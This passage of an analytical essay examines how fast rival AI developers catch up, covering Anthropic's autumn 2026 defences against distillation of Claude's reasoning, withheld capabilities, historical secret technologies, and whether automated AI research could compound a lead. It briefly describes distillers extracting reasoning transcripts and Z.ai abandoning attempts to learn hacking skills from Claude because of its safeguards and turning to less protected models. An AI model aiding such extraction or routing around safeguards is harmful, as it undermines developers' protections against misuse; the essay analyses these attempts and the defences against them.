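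If Khan is roughly right, distillation halves the time that Chinese developers need to catch up, but they would still do so within about a year without it. The delay would lose them customers and would matter more if progress sped up.

### The defences of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened access to their models' reasoning in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has described its measures in more detail. Distillers value the reasoning more than the final answer because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how records of Claude's reasoning can move between accounts, runs a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and restricts repeat offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Preserved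 thinking* explains that, on the company's newest models, the limits on how software may handle those records apply to every account that uses its programming interface.

On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before. It said the classifier's false alarm rate was below 0.1%. Anthropic might lose about 5% to 7% of its revenue because of these measures. Some honest developers have had to rewrite software that relied on the old rules, and since 24 September they have sometimes had to pay for requests that Anthropic blocked.

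Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* warns that Anthropic measured the reported fall internally and does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. The figure also covers only what Anthropic can see, and Martindale considered conversations bought from third parties harder to control than direct collection.

Whitfill asked whether a company could enforce a ban on using its model against it. Anthropic could not do so reliably for at least the first half of 2026. With these measures, it apparently can now enforce the ban for reasoning transcripts, if it accepts the drawbacks, but a rival can still use Claude as a research assistant through an account that looks ordinary.

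The defences will also help test how much distillation matters. If it halves the lag, and the other American companies protect their models equally well, Chinese models released in 2027 should be noticeably further behind. If the gap stays about the same, Chinese developers were keeping up mainly through engineering and published research.

### Advances that rivals matched without access

A follower can distil a model only if it can use that model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which it has made available to the general public. So the clearest evidence about unreleased advances comes from the few capabilities that companies announced and then withheld.

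On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it would not release a model that strong for months. Two days later Google announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini model, and the olympiad's graders had confirmed Google's result. Google could not have copied OpenAI in two days, and both companies had been working on the problem at the same time.

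DeepSeek took longer to match the result, but its case is better evidence about followers. On 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. The delay was almost the same as the one between o1-preview and R1, although this time DeepSeek could not use OpenAI's model and had no paper to read.

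DeepSeek also had to go beyond R1's recipe, because Olympiad problems ask for proofs, which it had left out of R1's training. It trained one model to judge proofs and used those judgements to reward another for writing them. OpenAI had not explained how its own model learned to write proofs, but its announcement showed that a language model could learn to, and that may have been all the help DeepSeek needed. However, DeepSeek graded its own results, and other strong reasoning models, including GPT-5, had become public in the meantime.

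In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. AISI found that the model could finish the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. Weeks later AISI reported a similar result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public on 23 April.

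OpenAI must have trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before it could react to Anthropic's announcement. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept that model from people who might misuse it, but gave Anthropic a lead of only weeks in the ability itself.

Followers with less compute have been slower to match frontier hacking ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at hacking that the US government's testing centre had assessed, but it still trailed the frontier by months. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to other American models whose protections it judged weaker. One company's safeguards therefore can't protect a capability if another company releases a less protected model that has it.

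In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had obtained a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts the model had written. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withheld the model, but it showed rivals that such a model was possible and gave them a demanding target and a small set of finished outputs. The 722 manuscripts are far too few to distil a model in the way DeepSeek distilled R1, but rivals can see from them which kinds of problem had become solvable. It is too early to know how long a rival will take to match the model.

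Rivals do not always match a model quickly after it is announced. No rival overtook o3 in the 117 days between its announcement and its release. Rivals already knew the method, but o3 seems to have needed extra compute, which they couldn't get from an announcement.

### What the withheld cases can tell us about silent ones

These cases count against the simplest version of the critics' reply, which is that rivals can't match a capability as long as nobody outside the developer can use the model. Google and OpenAI each matched a withheld model within weeks, and DeepSeek matched one in about four months with far less compute than either company.

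Keeping an advance secret also gives little protection when several well-funded laboratories are pursuing the same idea with similar methods and amounts of compute. Google did not need OpenAI's news to reach a gold-medal score, and OpenAI did not need Anthropic's to train GPT-5.5. In both cases, the rival would probably have matched the advance at about the same time if the first company had said nothing.

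DeepSeek's olympiad result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much later it would have come without OpenAI's and Google's announcements. When a smaller developer learns that something works, it doesn't have to spread its compute over many ideas. It would lose that help if the leading developers stopped announcing their results.

The sample is also biased because it contains only advances that companies chose to reveal. A company has a motive to reveal an advance when it suspects that a rival is about to announce the same one, and OpenAI may have hurried in July 2025 for that reason. A company has less reason to reveal a discovery that no rival is close to making, so such discoveries would be missing from the sample even if they existed.

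If a company doesn't announce an advance, rivals might not match it for years, and outsiders would have no way to notice. They could measure the lead only afterwards, if the company disclosed when it made the discovery.

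## How long secret technologies stayed ahead in the past

Governments and companies have occasionally revealed, decades later, how long they kept a discovery secret. Historians also know a good deal about Cold War arms races, in which each side knew roughly what the other was building. Few of these cases closely resemble AI, but they give some idea of how long a lead lasts against a capable rival.

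### Rivals who knew what they were chasing

In the distant past, knowing that a product existed often did little to help outsiders make it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* recounts that China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years and punished with death anyone who revealed the method. The Romans paid high prices for the cloth but never learned to make it. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans did not master it until the eighteenth century.

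Bostrom roughly estimated the gap between the leader and its nearest follower for six technologies that mattered to both the United States and the Soviet Union. He thinks such gaps have narrowed because knowledge now spreads faster. The last column below uses his dates to add the third country that built each technology itself.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, after 7 years |
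| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | Britain, after 5 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, after 8 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, after 42 years |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | China, after 12 years |
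| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, after 9 years |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. That holds for the first follower, but the three shortest lags are probably weak evidence about copying. The superpowers were developing large rockets at the same time, so a gap of one or four months mostly reflects which of them finished first. Similarly, OpenAI and Google reached the same olympiad score within days of each other.

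The third country to develop each technology took between 5 and 42 years, although it too knew that the technology was possible. The 42-year figure is for human spaceflight. China did not start the programme that put its first astronaut into orbit until 1992, so it made little effort for most of that time.

Bostrom warned that the lags depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. The one-month lag in human spaceflight is based on an American flight that lasted about 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit. Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth, and an American first did so ten months after him.

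### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. Soviet scientists had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass all spied at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that researchers had identified a fourth Soviet spy, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, about 75 years after he began passing on information.

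According to the online report *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The second copy was valuable because the Soviets feared that the first might be American disinformation, and the leaders of the Soviet bomb project had reason to expect execution if the test failed. Other spies supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, a tiny sample of enriched uranium and part of a bomb's trigger.

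The design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, most of which the Western Allies had bought up. The Soviets' poor ore was a problem for the simpler type of bomb, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, but it was good enough for making plutonium. The Western effort to control uranium might have worked much better if the plutonium design had stayed secret.

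The Americans also gave useful information away. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, they published the Smyth Report, an official history. According to the Nuclear Museum, it described the secret sites and the basic physics of the weapon. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of new engineers.

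Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. A 1994 Federation of American Scientists newsletter mentioned estimates of about two years. Gordin noted that the Soviets laboriously checked everything they received. He left open whether the spies had saved any time, though they had certainly removed a lot of uncertainty.

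*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but treats his estimate as an educated guess. If he was right, the Soviet lag would have been roughly 66 to 89 months without spies, so espionage shortened it by between a quarter and a half.

Even with the American design, the Soviets took about four years to build an atomic bomb after starting their crash programme in August 1945, while the Americans had taken about three. The war had devastated much of Soviet industry, which explains part of the difference, but the case shows that a follower does not always move faster than the leader did.

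### Whether a bomb had only one secret

Some American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret was that an atomic bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Wellerstein (2015), replying to readers of *Why spy?*, writes that these scientists were trying to resist tighter secrecy. They assumed it was meant to preserve a permanent American monopoly, which was hopeless because physicists everywhere can study the same nature.

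Wellerstein contrasted this with the view of better-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. They thought a bomb also required many tricks of the trade and a lot of industrial know-how, which a country starting from scratch would have to reinvent. They considered secrecy worthwhile if it made the bomb more expensive for others and delayed them by a few years. Wellerstein thought both views had some merit.

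Groves was far too optimistic about the delay. In December 1945 he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren, and the Soviet test came less than four years later. But the scientists' argument doesn't explain why the Soviets took even that long. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that physicists in several countries knew what a bomb might mean for the world before anyone built one. Proof that it worked gave their governments a reason to spend heavily. Most of the spending then went on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and Wellerstein notes that the Soviets had to work out most of how to do this for themselves.

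The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed Groves's side of the argument in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. They interviewed American weapons designers, who relied on judgement built up over years of tests and work with older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that later nuclear powers had come closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. Britain, for example, did not test its own bomb until 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The article also suggested that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if designers retired without training successors.

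### Which hydrogen bomb counts

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. The United States first tested one in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission. It tested what Bostrom calls its first "true" hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Bostrom's table lists the 1953 test, but his 36-month lag is the gap between the American test and the 1955 one.

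The American starting date is debatable too. The 1952 device weighed more than 70 tonnes and needed a refrigeration plant, so nobody could have used it in a war. The United States tested a version small enough for an aircraft to carry in March 1954.

| American test | Soviet test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952, the first large fusion explosion | August 1953, with some fusion | 9 months |
| November 1952 | November 1955, a true hydrogen bomb | 37 months |
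| March 1954, small enough to carry | November 1955 | 21 months |

R1's lag behind o1-preview depends on a similar choice about which release counts as the match.

The American government guarded the design of the hydrogen bomb for decades. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine from publishing an account by Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance who had figured out how the weapon worked. The government eventually dropped the case, and Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something Morland could uncover had really been a secret. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs.

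China took three years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, and France took eight. Both knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so the difference must have come from something else, such as how much effort each country made or how soon its scientists found the right idea.

### Discoveries that nobody announced

Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be more like AI than weapons are, because nobody has to build factories to use them. His example is public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, people exchanging coded messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system, the recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them, so strangers can communicate securely.

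James Ellis proposed the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970 at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key in public in 1974. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence services. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method like Cocks's, now known as RSA, in 1978. GCHQ did not make its work public until 1997.

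The other well-known case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the results to work out the key. IBM's researchers knew about it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, also knew about it and wanted it kept secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it in about 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known.

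| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by others | Lead | Outsiders learned of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | Nearly 7 years | 1997 |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1978 | About 4 years | 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974 | 1976 | About 3 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | About 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

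All of these leads except the one in key agreement are longer than the 36 months that Bostrom gives for the hydrogen bomb, and the last is more than three times as long as any lead in his table. Keeping the discoveries' existence secret probably helped, because nobody outside could aim for them. But very few people outside the intelligence agencies studied cryptography in the early 1970s, so the lead from a secret discovery in a crowded field might not last nearly as long.

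DES also shows that publishing a finished product does not always reveal the idea behind it. The American government published the complete cipher in 1975, including number tables that IBM had chosen to resist differential cryptanalysis. Academics studied the tables for years, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. They understood IBM's choice only after discovering the attack themselves. AI models are harder to protect in this way, because rivals can distil them.

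### What the leads were worth

Wu pointed out that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not give the United States control of the world, but it is less clear whether it could have. In Katja Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and had good air defences. Grace added that even if the United States had dominated the world, no small group inside the country could easily have done so.

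The Soviet Union benefited a good deal from getting the bomb when it did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1948 because he feared the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. If spies had not brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

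GCHQ gained almost nothing from its lead of several years, because the calculations were too slow for the computers of the time and Williamson was unsure whether the method was secure. The academics and companies that developed the idea after 1976 benefited more, because computers were getting cheaper and more people needed to send secure messages. A laboratory that finds a better way to train AI could use it immediately, so it would gain more from its lead.

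Differential cryptanalysis was probably worth far more to the NSA. For 16 years, designers elsewhere didn't know to defend against it. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT introduced a cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir later broke. Coppersmith wrote that publishing the technique would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many foreign ciphers the agency broke this way.

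Keeping a technology secret can also make it less useful. During the Second World War, Britain decrypted German military messages and used them to warn Stalin of Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. According to Bostrom, Stalin did not believe the warning, partly because the British would not tell him how they knew.

### Known designs that took decades to copy

Military aircraft are good evidence that a rival can know what it wants to copy and still need decades to do it. Copying used to be much faster. Britain put HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, into service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by October 1909. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) compare that race with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex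 that copying them no longer saves much time or money, even with global trade and hacking.

The United States revealed its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, in 1988. China first flew a stealth fighter, the J-20, in January 2011 and put it into service in 2017. At the time of that first flight, Cheung (2011) judged that Chinese materials, sensors and engines were still well short of the world's best. The National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* reported that China's two most modern fighters then in production relied on engines imported from Russia, although China had been developing its own since the 1980s.

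Gilli and Gilli do not think theft solves this problem. In The Washington Post, they argued that a former NSA director need not worry so much about hacking robbing the United States of its technological advantage. Many of the difficulties appear only when a company builds and tests the machine. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli describe years of testing to remove tiny flaws, any of which could cause a failure or make the aircraft visible to an enemy.

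Their title is now out of date, because China fits its own engines to the J-20 and flew two newer stealth designs in December 2024. The complexity of stealth fighters delayed China for decades but did not stop it. China may also not have needed an equal aircraft to deter the United States, because a slightly weaker rival can be strong enough, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued.

### Which obstacles apply to software

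Proof that something works attracts effort in AI, as it did in physics. Even an unannounced discovery would probably stay secret for less time than differential cryptanalysis did, because thousands of AI researchers are testing similar ideas and several companies can afford large experiments. This comparison would be unreliable if AI systems did most of the research inside one company.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium ore. In the Soviet case, a leaked idea weakened controls on materials because the plutonium design made poor ore good enough. A leaked algorithmic secret would similarly help a rival with too few chips. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on information and on materials may therefore work better together. A chip shortage differs somewhat from an ore shortage, though, because developers can rent chips in another country.

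Copying an AI model would probably take less time than the comparison with jet engines suggests. Software needs no special alloys, every copy is identical, and a failed training run wastes money but does not cause a plane crash. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models in days. The closest equivalent to the jet engine designers' tacit knowledge is a sense of which experiments are worth running. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who describes students learning this partly from their advisers' faces when they propose a project. Spies would find that sense hard to steal, although a rival can hire the people who have it.

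Soviet engineers who had the bomb's design still had to build reactors, but a stolen AI model is ready to use. Bostrom noted that a thief could carry an AI on a portable memory device. Stolen research notes are more like the bomb's design, and how much they help depends on who receives them. Holloway thought that the Soviets used their information so well because their own physicists were already advanced. Bostrom similarly compared a project that lags too far behind to a racing cyclist who no longer gets shelter from the wind from the riders in front. A developer close to the frontier may get a great deal from a leaked method that a weaker one could not use.

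*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that simple, abstract ideas are the easiest for spies to pass on, so spying would matter more if AI progress depends on a few key insights than if it comes mainly from larger models and more compute.

The lags in Bostrom's table vary in large part because some countries tried harder than others to catch up. The superpowers spent enormous sums because each feared the other, while the third country often waited years to begin. AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to match one another, so the short lags are probably the better guide for rich companies and the long ones for everyone else.

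Bostrom did not expect lags to disappear even between well-matched rivals. One team may have better staff or be luckier with its ideas, and a rival may need many months to switch approaches after seeing that its own is worse. He also compared the historical lags with how fast AI might improve. In one of his examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become vastly superhuman. A project with a six-month lead would then have a vastly superhuman AI three months before its rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement.

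### Secrets missing from the record

The hidden cases are known only because someone else made the same discovery and the original holder later admitted to having it first. If GCHQ had stayed silent in 1997, historians would still credit public-key cryptography to Diffie and Hellman. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered are missing from the table, so the known cases probably make secret leads look shorter than they are.

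Time also distorts the record, because recent secrets can enter it only if they were short-lived. If a company made a discovery in 2015 and kept its lead for 16 years, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis, outsiders would not hear of it until 2031. Historians took about 75 years to uncover Seborer's spying, even though it was part of one of the most closely studied episodes of the twentieth century.

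Secrets missing from the historical record cannot have given anyone open control of the world, because people would have noticed, but they could still have mattered a great deal. Allied codebreaking, for example, changed the course of the Second World War. Germany did not realise how much of its traffic the Allies were reading, and the British government kept the full story from the public until the 1970s.

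## Whether automated research inside a laboratory could widen a lead

A bomb design or a cipher cannot do research, but an AI model might. A laboratory whose best model helps to build the next one would have an advantage that GCHQ and the Manhattan Project lacked, and some critics of the copying argument think it could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot close. That depends on four conditions:

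1. The leader's internal model is well ahead of any model its rivals can use. Otherwise they can do research with one that is just as good.
2. The internal model speeds up research as a whole, including the choice of experiments and the wait for results as well as the writing of code.
3. Each improvement makes the model a better researcher, by enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.
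4. A shortage of compute does not cancel the gains.

A better internal model can widen a laboratory's lead for a while by speeding up research. The lead compounds only if the resulting improvements also speed up further research and the laboratory has enough compute to continue.

### A leader and a follower at different speeds

Suppose AI lets the leader advance at twice the old pace, while a follower that can use only released models advances at 1.5 times the old pace. If the follower starts behind by the amount of progress that used to take six months, it needs 6 / 1.5 = 4 months to reach the leader's starting point.

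Over the next year, the leader makes 24 old-pace months of progress and the follower makes 18. The follower is then 12 old-pace months behind and needs 12 / 1.5 = 8 calendar months to cover that distance.

| Follower's pace (the leader's is 2) | Gap after a year, in old-pace months | Time to catch up at the start | Time to catch up after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 months | 18 months |
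| 1.5 | 12 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 months |

In the middle row, the delay drops from six months to four as soon as AI speeds up the follower's research, but it returns to six months half a year later and keeps growing. In the bottom row, both companies speed up equally, and the follower ends up closer in time than it was before AI did any research.

The example leaves out what the follower learns from the leader. Gan assumed that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At that rate, the follower would recover about 0.64 old-pace months in the first month while losing 0.5 to the leader's greater speed, and the gap would shrink to about five months after a year. At half that rate, the gap would grow to between seven and eight months. Nobody has measured the rate of diffusion, but these results suggest that a modest difference in speed widens a lead only if the follower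 learns little from the leader.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its unreleased work than most companies have. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

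METR learned of three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Training of the oldest had therefore ended at least three months before METR published its assessment on 5 November. This fits the AI Futures Project's guess that companies announce a capability three to nine months after developing it.

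The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. That argument is much harder to make once the internal models are included. Rivals and governments that watch only public releases could therefore miss a lead that is starting to grow.

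Published evidence doesn't show how many months of progress separate a company's internal models from the best ones its rivals can use. A company can also get more out of the same model by running far more copies than a customer could afford.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep private any models that could do AI research, and a fifth expected public release. One reason to withhold the models was the fear of helping rivals. Ten interviewees also mentioned compute, because chips that serve customers cannot run AI researchers at the same time. Another ten mentioned pressure to earn revenue, which pushes towards release. Field and colleagues invited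 182 people, partly through personal contacts, so the sample wasn't random.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and much of it is about how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research.

| Claim | Date | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software | May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
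| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | August 2026 | Anthropic, about itself, with its own models doing the rating |
| OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI, about itself |
| Staff are about 12 times as productive with the best internal model | October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews |
| Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | October 2026 | METR, using Anthropic's benchmark index |

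The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI defines its "intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher is March 2028.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the same as a company's. In May, METR (2026) had already reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in its surveys.

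A twelvefold gain for individuals could still mean only a doubling of the company's speed. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. Even an infinitely fast AI could then raise the company's speed by only about another 10%, unless it also took over some of the remaining 45%, which might include waiting for training runs or deciding what to try.

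METR's own measurement used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains for its models, including unreleased ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

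Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better.

Anthropic's own estimates have been lower. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's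 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speedup could give rivals a roadmap. Anthropic therefore regards its way of automating research as an algorithmic secret and believes that rivals without it are moving more slowly than they could.

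McCandlish also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much, and that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. So there is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research at one company, but only of a single doubling, and a compounding lead would need the pace to keep rising.

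### Whether improvements feed back

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether, once AI could do every task in AI research, software improvements alone could make progress faster and faster with a fixed stock of chips. Software here means training methods, model designs, data and everything else except hardware.

Automated AI researchers could improve the software they run on, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, and those would improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last. Forethought illustrates how these two effects interact with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers.

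If the second doubling of the research workforce takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Both cases have diminishing returns because each doubling takes more papers than the last, but in the faster case the workforce grows more quickly than the number of papers needed.

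Forethought summarises this with a returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. As an equation:

software = constant × (total research effort)^r

To double the software, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The AI workforce doubles with the software, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. Every doubling therefore takes the same time if *r* is 1, and less time than the last if *r* is above 1.

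The next table uses this formula with a first doubling time of one month, as in Forethought's illustration. The last column adds a rival that has the same compute, starts 30 days later and learns nothing from the leader.

| *r* | Days taken by each of the first five doublings | Days until the leader's software is 32 times better | Rival's improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 | 27 times |
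| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 | 16 times |
| 2 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 85 | 5 times |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 | 3 times |

The rival stays 30 days behind in every row, but the difference in ability depends heavily on *r*. With *r* at 0.7, the month's lead gives the leader little advantage by the end. With *r* at 2, the leader ends up with software about seven times as good as the rival's. A rival 130 days behind, as DeepSeek was with R1, would not yet have started when the leader finished its fifth doubling.

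Forethought estimated *r* by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of people working on it had grown. For image recognition, it used Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

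Forethought then raised its estimate to roughly 1 to 4, because these figures leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and don't fully count new abilities. It cut this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, since past researchers had more compute each year to test ideas on.

That range has 1 near the middle, so it does not settle whether progress would accelerate. Forethought called acceleration "at least decently likely" but said nobody could be confident either way. The historical estimates also use the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. The image-recognition figure covers only the computing power needed to train a model, while the argument depends partly on the computing power needed to run one. Eventually *r* must fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought saw no reason to expect that limit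 to lie just above human level.

### Whether compute sets the limit

Critics object that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips. If automated researchers produced a thousand times more ideas without more compute, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 named compute as a possible limit on automated research.

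In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) tested a version of this objection. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only in large models. A laboratory short of compute could easily overlook an advance of the second kind, because it may do nothing for a small model or even make it worse.

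The team trained a language model with about 165 million parameters, a scaled-down GPT-2, with and without several well-known improvements. It then calculated how much extra compute the unimproved model would have needed to match the improved one. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. By the team's reading of earlier research, advances that depend on scale have cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and the largest of these was the transformer. Josephson estimated that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains.

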